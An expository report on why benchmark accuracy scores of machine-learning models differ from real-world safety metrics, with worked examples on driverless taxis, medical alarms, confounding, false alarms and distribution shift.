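# Safety metrics and benchmark metrics for systems that use machine learning

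## What benchmarks, safety metrics and confounders are

Machine learning (ML) is a way of building software from examples. To make a car recognise pedestrians, engineers fit a model, which is a large set of adjustable numbers, to many labelled pictures instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Cars, hospital alarms and chatbots contain machine-learning models. An ML-enabled system is the whole product, including the model, the other parts, the safeguards and the users.

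*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies consensus report on systems whose failure can injure people, distinguishes benchmark metrics from safety metrics. A benchmark is a set of data points on which researchers compare models, and a benchmark metric is the resulting score, such as the share of right answers. A safety metric measures or controls an operational variable, a real-world quantity such as injuries per million miles, while holding as many confounders as possible constant. A confounder affects both where people use a system and how often harm occurs there, which distorts comparisons of harm rates.

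ImageNet, the best-known benchmark in computer vision, is a collection of photographs, each labeled with the name of an object in it. A model's score is the share of photographs for which its answer matches the label. Every model gets the same photographs, so differences in score come from the models and not from the pictures. This strength helped bring about modern computer vision when the success of one neural network on ImageNet in 2012 persuaded the field to adopt neural networks. However, a wrong answer on the benchmark only lowers the model's score and doesn't hurt anyone.

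The National Academies limit "safety" to the physical well-being of people, property and the environment. Their committee focused on systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. It left out chatbots, though it acknowledged that they can also do harm. This report also covers chatbots and medical advice, because a wrong answer about a drug dose can physically injure someone.

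### The basic terms

A hazard is a potential source of harm. For example, the software of a driverless taxi approaching a pedestrian crossing may fail to detect a woman stepping off the kerb. Harm is the injury itself or, in the wider definition that the National Academies adapt from an international standard, any damage to health, property or the environment. Severity is how bad the harm is, from a bruise to a death. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and engineers often define it as expected harm. No system has zero risk. Calling the taxi safe means that its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. That level differs between passenger and military aircraft, for example.

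We learn little from two crashes in a year until we know how far the taxis drove. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, here the miles driven, and a rate is the number of harmful events divided by the exposure. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), American drivers have about 6.7 million police-reported crashes a year over some 3.2 trillion miles, or 2.1 crashes per million miles. The rate depends heavily on how severe an event must be to count. In 2018 there were 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles on the same roads, or one death for roughly every 180 reported crashes. The rate also depends on the unit of exposure. Airlines count flights, and their fatality risk in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. The National Academies note that at that rate a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

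Deaths are so rare per mile that a small fleet may drive for years without one. Analysts then use a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure and stands in for the one that matters. For the taxi, the proxy might be hard braking near crossings. It is useful only if somebody has shown that fleets that brake hard more often also injure more people.

A rate needs a comparator: human drivers on the same streets, for example, or hospital care without the new alarm. The choice matters a great deal. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) discusses an estimate for ride-hail drivers in San Francisco of one crash per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million miles. That is some thirty times the national figure above, which leaves out crashes that nobody reported to the police and includes long stretches of easy road. The same taxi could look excellent beside one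 number and poor beside the other. (Crash researchers often call a human crash rate a "benchmark". *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), for instance, cites two comparisons of driverless taxis with "human benchmarks". Here the word for such a rate is always comparator, and a benchmark is always a set of test items.)

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, including places, speeds, weather and users. It can be narrow. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW established the safety of a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, but only in motorway traffic jams and only up to 60 km/h. A crash rate from that domain can't be used to estimate the crash rate on city streets. A related problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a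 model and the data it receives in use. The National Academies give the example of an imaging model trained on a university hospital's patients and then installed in a hospital that treats veterans or people from rural areas. The error rate rises because kinds of patients who were rare in the first hospital are common in the second.

### Why 97% accuracy and one in a billion have different units

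The National Academies compare the best vision model, which they say classifies 97.0% of ImageNet correctly, with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. They conclude that existing learning methods cannot close this gap alone, so engineers must design systems that fail far less often than their learned parts. The conclusion is sound, but the two numbers are not directly comparable.

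The 97.0% is the per-image top-5 accuracy reported in Tan and Le's *EfficientNet* (2019). This measure is generous because the model makes five guesses and is counted as correct if any of them matches the label. With one guess, the same model reached 84.3%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues tested ten models for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), and the best reached about 91% with one guess. They also found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, so a model that made no mistakes would still score below 100%.

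One in a billion is a rate per hour of operation and a standard figure in aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), records how British regulators derived it through their work on Concorde. They took the prevailing rate of severe accidents to be one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems, which allowed one per ten million hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred distinct failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe. Dividing the allowance equally among them gave each condition an average probability of one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is higher for less severe conditions, at about one in ten million per hour for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a small number of people. Meeting the numerical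 limit is not sufficient by itself, because the FAA also requires, as a rule, that no single failure can lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

Getting from images to hours takes two further quantities:

harmful failures per hour = images per hour × chance of misreading an image × chance that a misread image leads to harm

Suppose the taxi's camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the model misreads 3% of them, or 1,080 an hour. To stay within one catastrophe per billion hours, no more than about one misread image in a trillion can lead to a catastrophe. Whether the taxi meets this limit depends on factors that ImageNet doesn't measure, such as how often someone is in the taxi's way, whether the model reads the next image correctly, and whether a radar detects what the model missed.

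Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) made a conversion of this kind in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, for a robot that works beside people and predicts their movements from camera images. They put the chance of a dangerous failure at no more than 9.5 in ten million per hour, in a test setting where a person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour within the robot's workspace. If the risk is proportional to that time, a worker who spends 23 minutes of each hour there faces about ten times the hourly risk with the same camera and model.

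Which images a model misreads matters as much as how many. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out that missing a vehicle close to the car may be dangerous, while missing one far away may make no difference. They criticise a published template for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. The template's sample claims are that the whole car has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that one component, a detector, correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't connect the detection rate to the crash rate.

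A well-designed system can also be much better than its parts. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car with three sensors that brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians, which gives estimated failure chances of about 1, 2 and 3 in a thousand. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that the car does not react is about 1.1 in 100,000, roughly a hundred times lower than for a single sensor. Heavy rain that blinds two sensors at once would break that assumption and undo much of the gain, and separate accuracy figures for each sensor would not reveal this risk.

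### Confounding: an example with two roads

Even a rate in the right units can mislead. Imagine a company that reports crashes per million miles for its driverless taxis and for human drivers. On motorways both crash once per million miles. On city streets, with their crossings and parked cars, both crash four times per million miles. The taxis are exactly as safe as the humans on each kind of road. But the taxis drive 90% of their miles on motorways and the humans only 40%. If each group drives ten million miles, the records look like this:

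| | Motorway miles | Motorway crashes | Street miles | Street crashes | Crashes per million miles overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | 9 million | 9 | 1 million | 4 | 1.3 |
| Human drivers | 4 million | 4 | 6 million | 24 | 2.8 |

The overall rates, 1.3 and 2.8, make the taxis appear 54% safer only because of where they drive. Road type is the confounder because it affects both where the company sends its taxis and how often anyone crashes.

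Comparing the rates separately for each type of road removes the taxis' apparent advantage, because taxis and human drivers both have a rate of 1 on motorways and 4 on streets. An analyst who wants a single number can instead weight the human drivers' rates by the taxis' mix of roads, which is 90% motorways and 10% streets. The human drivers' rate is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, the same as the taxis'.

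Confounding can also make a more dangerous system look safer. If the taxis crashed 50% more often than the humans on each type of road, they would have 1.5 crashes per million motorway miles and 6 per million street miles. Their overall rate would then be 1.95, still 30% lower than the humans' 2.8. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

It also distorts comparisons over time. Suppose the taxi company in the first example expands into the city, and the motorway share of its miles falls from 90% to 50%. The taxis' overall rate rises from 1.3 to 2.5, although their rate on each type of road stays the same. Anyone who looked only at the overall rate would blame a software update released in the same month. Deployed systems rarely stay in one setting. The National Academies name continuously changing conditions as a main reason why the accuracy of an ML-enabled system is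 hard to assess in use, and partly for that reason they argue for metrics tied to particular tasks and operating scenarios.

Splitting the data corrects only for confounders that were recorded on both sides of the comparison. If the taxis stop running in heavy rain and the human records lack the weather, the comparison is misleading again, even within each road type. Each split also leaves fewer events to count. The taxis' street rate in the table rests on four crashes, so one more or less would change it by a quarter. An analyst can also hold too much constant. If the taxis crash less because they drive more slowly, a comparison at equal speeds removes a real benefit of the system. Speed in that case is part of how the system works, unlike road type, which came with the assignment.

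Kinds of study differ mainly in how they deal with this problem. Theoretical work fixes the conditions by assumption. Experiments on test data give every model the same items, which tightly controls the comparison but leaves out exposure and harm. Reviews that pool benchmark scores must account for all other differences between the models, such as size. In simulation, engineers can replay a scene with a single component exchanged, and in a closed-loop test the model's output changes what happens next, as it would on the road. The main uncertainty is then whether the simulated world resembles the real one. Hospital and crash records cover real use and real harm, but nobody assigned patients or streets at random, so analysts can adjust only for what was recorded. Hospitals can also test a finished model on records from a place or time not used to build it, which is called external validation.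 This exposes distribution shift but cannot show whether patients fare better when doctors act on the model's output. A randomised trial can show this because it assigns the system by chance, which on average balances all confounders, including those nobody recorded.

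## Theory: how accuracy and risk come apart

Two formulas are enough to show why a more accurate model can be more dangerous. Accuracy is an average in which every test item has the same weight:

accuracy = items answered correctly ÷ all items

Risk is a sum over scenarios, which are kinds of situation such as turning right across a crossing or merging onto a motorway:

risk = sum over scenarios of (how often the scenario occurs × chance of an error in it × chance that the error leads to harm × severity of the harm)

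A benchmark measures only the chance of an error, averaged over whatever mix of scenarios its makers collected. The score leaves out how often each scenario occurs in use, what happens after an error and how severe the harm is.

The last three factors follow *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026). In that paper, the chance of failure reflects model quality, the chance that a failure leads to harm reflects controls and human oversight, and severity reflects the stakes of the decision. The paper assumes that harm never occurs without a failure. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) drops this assumption because harm can also come from misuse or from a system that works as intended. For example, a van may run into the back of a taxi that correctly detected a pedestrian and braked hard. The risk sum excludes such cases because it covers only harm that begins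 with an error.

Failures can be less frequent in one situation than in another but more likely to be severe. *When and How Severely* (2026) reports how driving models performed with noise in their camera images. The models tolerated more noise at stop signals and intersections than in lane keeping, so they failed less often in those two situations. But 11.8% of the failures at stop signals and 8.8% of those at intersections were highly severe, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping.

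Standard training also gives every example equal weight (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*). Engineers can correct for this by giving dangerous scenes extra weight or adding more of them to the training data. Otherwise, according to the National Academies, learning methods tend to reach a low overall error rate by making more mistakes in rare cases.

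### Two models compared

Suppose that 99% of a taxi's cases are ordinary scenes and 1% are pedestrians at dusk. Model A is right 98% of the time in both. Model B is right 99.5% of the time in ordinary scenes but only 70% of the time at dusk. An error leads to harm once in 10,000 times in ordinary scenes and once in 10 times at dusk, and all harms are equally severe. In a million cases:

| | Errors, ordinary scenes | Errors, dusk | Accuracy | Harms, ordinary scenes | Harms, dusk | All harms |
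|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 19,800 | 200 | 98.0% | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Model B | 4,950 | 3,000 | 99.2% | 0.5 | 300 | about 300 |

B makes fewer than half as many errors as A but causes about 14 times as much harm. Its advantage in ordinary scenes prevents only 1.5 harms per million cases. An improvement of 0.15 percentage points at dusk would prevent as many.

Real models can be more lopsided than B. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports tests of whether models can recognise that a robot has entered a failure state. RoboBrain2.5 classified every non-failure correctly but recognised only 1.6% of the failures. Qwen3-VL-32B classified 94.8% of the non-failures correctly and recognised 33.2% of the failures. If failures made up 1% of states, RoboBrain2.5 would be 99.0% accurate and Qwen3-VL-32B 94.2%, although Qwen3-VL-32B detects about twenty times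 as many failures.

Weighting errors by severity can also change the ranking of a large group of systems. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) ranks 32 voice systems by accuracy and by severity-weighted risk per 100 calls. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order. Two systems handled ordinary calls well but carried out the spoken request in about 70% of calls where the speaker's voice gave a reason not to. The researchers chose the severity weights, and other plausible weights change the order in the middle of the risk ranking.

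### When the mix of scenarios changes

In winter, more of the taxi's trips take place at dusk. Suppose the share of dusk pedestrians rises from 1% to 5%, while each model performs exactly as before within each scenario. B's accuracy falls from 99.2% to 98.0%, a small change, but its harms rise from 300 to 1,500 per million cases. A's accuracy stays at 98% because A is equally accurate in both scenarios, yet its harms rise from 22 to 102. An engineer who monitored only A's accuracy would notice nothing. (Error rates within a scenario can rise as well, as experiments with shifted test data have measured.)

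Burton (2022) writes in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that a pass rate would be a good estimate of the failure rate in use only if every input were equally likely to cause a failure and the tests covered a large enough part of all possible inputs. Burton argues that machine-learning models are more likely to fail on some inputs than on others, and that nobody can fully describe the mix of inputs for something as complex as driving.

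*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) covers 34 models that answered the same questions. On the average question, 12% of the models made a high-risk error, but on the 15 worst questions, between 53% and 97% did. A clinic with many such cases would see high-risk errors at a rate far above 12%. Exposure also matters for general chatbots. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), types of harmful request with similarly high refusal rates differ more than a hundredfold in estimated real-world exposure.

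The National Academies propose benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm in each could be. Developers would have to keep risk below a tolerable level across a range of scenario mixes. In the taxi example, with dusk shares from 1% to 5%, they would judge each model by its worst result, which is 102 harms per million for A and 1,500 for B.

### Rare harm and false alarms

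Many ML-enabled systems give warnings, and the rarity of harm creates a problem of its own for them. An alarm's sensitivity is the share of real events that set it off. Its specificity is the share of harmless cases that don't. Suppose both are 99%, and the event occurs in one case out of 1,000, which is its base rate. Among 100,000 cases there are 100 real events, and the alarm catches 99 of them. It also goes off in 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are true. In general:

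share of alarms that are true = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

This alarm is 99% accurate, but a device that never went off would be 99.9% accurate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) therefore also reports precision, the share of alarms that are true, and recall, another name for sensitivity.

Precision, the share of alarms that are true, depends on both the test and how common the event is, while sensitivity and specificity depend only on the test. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) explains this for the search for extraterrestrial signals. If a second hospital has half as many such events per patient, the same alarm will be right there only 5% of the time.

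Stefan Axelsson described the base-rate problem in computer intrusion detection in 2000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats his example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Even if the test detects everyone who is ill, only about 1% of its positive results are correct. Erbacher (2022) reports in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions reaching one in a thousand. At one in a thousand, about 9% of the positive results in Axelsson's example would be correct. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms further but also misses more real events.

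An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. In Axelsson's example, a positive result raises the chance of disease from 0.01% to 1%, which may well justify a cheap second test. The same precision would be unacceptable in an alarm that makes a taxi brake hard on a motorway, because each false alarm could cause a crash. The risk sum should therefore include false alarms as errors with their own chance of harm.

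### Safeguards that catch only some errors

A safeguard lowers the chance that an error leads to harm, but rarely by the same amount for every error. Suppose a radar detects 90% of the vehicles that a camera model misses and 20% of the pedestrians. In 10,000 images, model C misses 90 vehicles and 10 pedestrians, and the radar also misses 9 + 8 = 17 of these on average. Model D makes half as many errors, missing 5 vehicles and 45 pedestrians, but the radar also misses 0.5 + 36 = 36.5 of these on average, more than twice as many as for C.

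*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for a monitor, a safeguard that watches a model while it runs. Safety gain is the safety that the monitor adds, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost when the monitor intervenes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a vision system for landing aircraft. A monitor that looks for images unlike the training data worked well on most kinds of corrupted image. Another type of monitor was less effective on those images, though in an earlier experiment it achieved similar safety gains at a much lower availability cost. Using the monitors together added nearly the sum of their separate safety gains, so they were catching largely different errors, but it also made the system available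 less often.

When the safeguard is a second model, both models may be wrong in the same cases, as the sensors in the earlier example are in heavy rain. If each model is wrong in 5% of cases, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases when their errors are independent, but in 2.5% when the second is wrong in half of the cases that the first gets wrong.

Language models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset and 60% on another, at least about double the baseline rates. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so models with better scores can be less useful for checking each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken majority voting. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer,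 but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### People who rely on a system that is usually right

People also check a model's output less carefully when the model has a good record. Suppose a model errs in 1% of cases and its users catch 90% of the errors, so one error per 1,000 cases gets through. An improved version errs in only 0.5% of cases, but its users have relaxed and catch just 40% of the errors, so three errors per 1,000 cases get through.

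Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* derives this effect from a simple model. A person can either follow the AI without effort or make an effort and be certain of finding the right answer, and makes the effort only when the AI's signal leaves enough doubt. Joint decisions are perfect when the AI is useless, because the person always makes the effort, and when the AI is perfect, because no effort is needed. They are worse when the AI's quality is between these extremes.

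Dell'Acqua then ran a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés with randomly assigned AI help. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* gives the accuracy of the two imperfect AIs as about 85% and 75%. Recruiters with the worse AI spent more time on each résumé and judged the applicants more accurately. Hiring is not a safety task, but because the AI help was randomly assigned, the result cannot be explained by more careful recruiters choosing the worse AI.

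A mistaken suggestion can also mislead experts in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The AI was simulated and made errors in 12 of the last 40 cases, so these figures don't transfer directly to clinics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra work.

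Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, calculated when a rational person should accept a model's answer. If a correct decision is worth 1, the person should accept when the model's confidence is at least

a − λ ÷ (1 + β)

where a is the person's own accuracy, λ is the cost of doing the task unaided and β is the penalty for a mistake. For a person who is always right (a = 1), with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 75%. Below it the person redoes the task, so the model's accuracy on those cases makes no difference to the final decision. A model can therefore gain accuracy where nobody uses its answers and lose it where people accept them. The practical evidence is weaker than the argument. When Bansal and colleagues trained models for the benefit of the team instead of for accuracy, the team's measured score rose on an artificial dataset, from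 0.593 to 0.654, but fell on all four real ones.

More reliable automation usually helps its users. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* summarises earlier research in which people with highly reliable aids decided faster and more accurately, while aids that were less than roughly 70–75% reliable could be worse than none. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI help raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items that the AI got right and made no significant difference on the others. People's reliance on a better model usually removes part of its benefit, but only sometimes all of it.

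### Predictions that change the outcome

Many predictions affect the data, but standard machine learning assumes that they don't, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out. A forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers onto other roads and so make the forecast wrong. In medicine this is often the purpose, since doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it.

Suppose a model estimates that each of 100 patients has a 40% chance of deteriorating. Doctors treat all of them, and 20 deteriorate instead of 40. The model appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two, although acting on its predictions spared 20 patients. This problem occurs with sepsis alerts in hospitals.

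The opposite case is worse, because the score improves while patients die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to treat fewer of them. It adopts a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate and stops treating patients with a poor prognosis, who have fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit from it.

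In a hypothetical example, the two groups are equally large, and with treatment, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Withholding treatment from the fast-growing group lowers its survival to 30%. A common measure of how well a model tells patients apart is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counted as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, while 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

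A falling AUC is not a reliable warning either. If doctors who used to treat nobody start giving high-risk patients an effective treatment, those patients do better, their outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients, and the AUC falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting, that a model whose predicted probabilities match the outcomes both before and after deployment has been useless for treatment decisions, because outcomes would have shifted if it had changed those decisions.

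### When accuracy does carry information about risk

Under some conditions accuracy and risk move together. If the test items have the same mix of scenarios as real use, and an error has the same expected harm in every scenario, the risk sum reduces to

risk = (1 − accuracy) × expected harm per error

Halving the error rate halves the risk only if safeguards and users catch the same share of errors whichever model is in use, and if predictions don't alter the outcomes. A camera that watches a single machine under fixed lighting may come close to these conditions, but a driverless taxi in a city does not.

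If one model makes fewer errors than another in every scenario, it has the lower risk for any mix of scenarios and any severities, as long as safeguards and users respond to both models alike and the errors within each scenario are of a similar kind. Separate scores for each scenario would show whether one model makes fewer errors in all of them. For A and B, they would show that neither does.

Engineers can also use a component's error rate to help estimate the whole system's risk once they understand how the component's errors lead to a hazard. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) recommends using a statistical upper bound on the error rate, which is more cautious than using the rate measured in a test.

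Benchmarks also cost little to run, and the National Academies consider it useful to evaluate the model alone during development. A test with 1,000 pictures of pedestrians at dusk would reveal about 20 errors by A and 300 by B before either model drove a taxi. Engineers have to choose the pictures deliberately, because a random sample of 1,000 cases would contain only about ten such scenes. They can then test every new version of the software on the same pictures and see at once whether an update has made the model worse at dusk.

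## Experiments on new and shifted test data

A company usually picks the model with the best test score and then installs it in places that the test did not cover. This makes sense only if that model is also the best in those places. Researchers can check whether it is with little effort by testing many models on both unused examples from the original source and examples from somewhere else, such as another hospital.

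### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, ran this experiment with more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model as a point, with its original accuracy on the horizontal axis and its new accuracy on the vertical axis. On many datasets the points lay almost exactly on a rising line, so a model's original accuracy was a good predictor of its new accuracy. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line accounts for, which is 1 when every point is on the line. R² was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on new photographs, which an earlier project had collected by closely following the original procedure. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classify land use in satellite images, tested on images from later years.

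The models lost accuracy on the new data but largely kept their order. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data almost always moved it along the line relating accuracy on the original test to accuracy on the new data. This finding encouraged trust in benchmarks because, as Miller and colleagues point out, where the line holds, an engineer can find the best model for the new setting by choosing the best one on the original test.

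The line predicts the order of the models much better than the original score predicts how often they will fail. It is straight only on a stretched scale:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1). Some datasets also need a constant added on the right. With a slope of 0.7, which Miller and colleagues used in a simulation, a model with 90% original accuracy gets about 82% on the new data, and a model with 98% gets about 92%. The better model stays ahead, but its error rate nearly quadruples.

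Miller and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for simple models. They assume that the shift moves the data in a random direction. When the data has very many dimensions, a random direction is almost unrelated to the features any particular model relies on, so the shift lowers the performance of all models in much the same way. The argument fails when the direction of the shift is related to those features.

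The clearest exception the paper reported was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models look for breast cancer. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the original hospitals were between 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% accurate on images from a new hospital. Of the datasets tested, Camelyon17 was also the closest to a use in which errors can injure people.

### Shortcuts that a new test set may not expose

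A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps a model guess the right label in its training data but does not hold everywhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained on lung images in which many of the collapsed lungs appeared with a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. The model learned to use the tube as a cue. A model that depends on this cue can miss a collapsed lung in patients who have not been treated yet and still need the diagnosis.

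Suppose that 80% of a hospital's images of collapsed lungs show a tube inserted as treatment, and no other images show one. A model that detects only tubes finds 80% of the collapsed lungs. It also finds 80% at a second hospital where the same share of these images is taken after treatment. The model seems to work well in a new place, even though it misses every untreated collapsed lung at both hospitals.

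Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, call a benchmark misspecified when its new data differ from the old in a way that doesn't make relying on a shortcut harmful. The test then cannot reveal which models use the shortcut. According to Stanford HAI, they examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections for testing models on shifted data, and found that many have this defect. Accuracy on the line therefore depends partly on how researchers chose the test sets.

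According to Salaudeen's *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is useful only if the spurious correlation reverses or becomes much weaker in the new data. Test sets with such a reversal don't show strong accuracy on the line. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) includes a toy example with handwritten digits in different colours. Standard methods had high accuracy when the colour usually agreed with the label, but did badly on a set in which the colour usually pointed to the wrong label.

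Accuracy on original and new data can stop rising together for reasons other than shortcuts. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the two move in opposite directions.

One could reasonably object that a pattern that also holds at the second hospital isn't spurious and that a model should be allowed to use it. Whether this is right depends on whether the pattern holds for nearly all patients there or only on average.

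### How an average hides a reversal

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for large groups of new examples on which models with higher accuracy on the original data had lower accuracy. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each task and recorded which new examples each model got right. They then used an algorithm called OODSelect to search for the subset of a given size on which original and new accuracy were most negatively correlated. Some examples will fit this pattern by chance, so they measured the correlation again on models not used in the search. The table gives the largest subsets on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

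| New test data | Models | New examples | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments, with a shift in the groups they mention | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Objects in another photo collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
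| Animals at another camera site | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections of images to distinguish X-rays that showed an abnormality from those that did not. Their accuracy on the original data had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on all the new X-rays together, but −0.60 with their accuracy on the subset of 55,000. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest or with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs.

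It may seem impossible for three quarters of the data to run against the overall trend. An invented example with 1,000 X-rays from a new hospital shows how it happens:

| | Original accuracy | 250 X-rays | Other 750 X-rays | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80% | 50% | 72% | 66.5% |
| Model Q | 85% | 70% | 70% | 70.0% |
| Model R | 90% | 90% | 68% | 73.5% |

R has the best original accuracy and the best overall accuracy at the new hospital, but it is the least accurate of the three for 750 of the 1,000 patients. Its large lead on the other 250 outweighs its small deficit on the 750. A hospital that saw only the last column would choose R and have no reason to check the two groups separately.

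Salaudeen and colleagues found that random subsets kept the positive correlation, so the reversal does not come from using fewer examples. On the X-rays and photographs that most models got wrong, the correlation was near zero, so the reversed subsets are not simply the hard cases. The reversal weakened but did not disappear when they searched for subsets with one family of neural networks and checked them with another.

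Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The paper rounds 77% to 75%. The best model need not be the worst on the subset, because a correlation of −0.3 is a weak tendency across hundreds or thousands of models. The check also used new models on the same X-rays, so it doesn't show which of a hospital's future patients belong to the group. The result may not carry over to newer kinds of model. When the researchers tested models trained on pictures and text together, original accuracy and accuracy on the reversed subsets were positively correlated on all the image datasets they list, with correlations of at least 0.62. They warn against reading this as robustness, since those models may have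 seen all of the data in training, or none of it.

Testing each group separately gives unreliable results when the groups are small. In all but one of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the rarest groups had only two examples each in the data used to choose between models, so a model could get both right by luck. On one dataset of faces, this led the researchers to choose a version that did worse on the final test than another available version.

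### Five reliability scores for 521 models

People use "reliability" to mean several properties, including accuracy on new data. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) scored 521 models on five of these properties. The tasks were recognising animals in photographs from automatic cameras, classifying land use in satellite images, and finding breast cancer in the Camelyon17 tissue images. The driving examples in the table follow a summary in the same paper.

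| Property | How the study scored it | Example in driving |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Share of right answers on unused data from the original source | Familiar city streets |
| Robustness to shift | Accuracy on shifted data divided by original accuracy, averaged over three shifts | Suburbs or a foreign city |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy on deliberately altered images divided by original accuracy | A traffic sign that someone has tampered with |
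| Calibration | How closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy | Lane changes judged 99% safe succeed 99% of the time |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | How well the model's outputs separate familiar images from unrelated ones | Extreme weather or a broken sensor |

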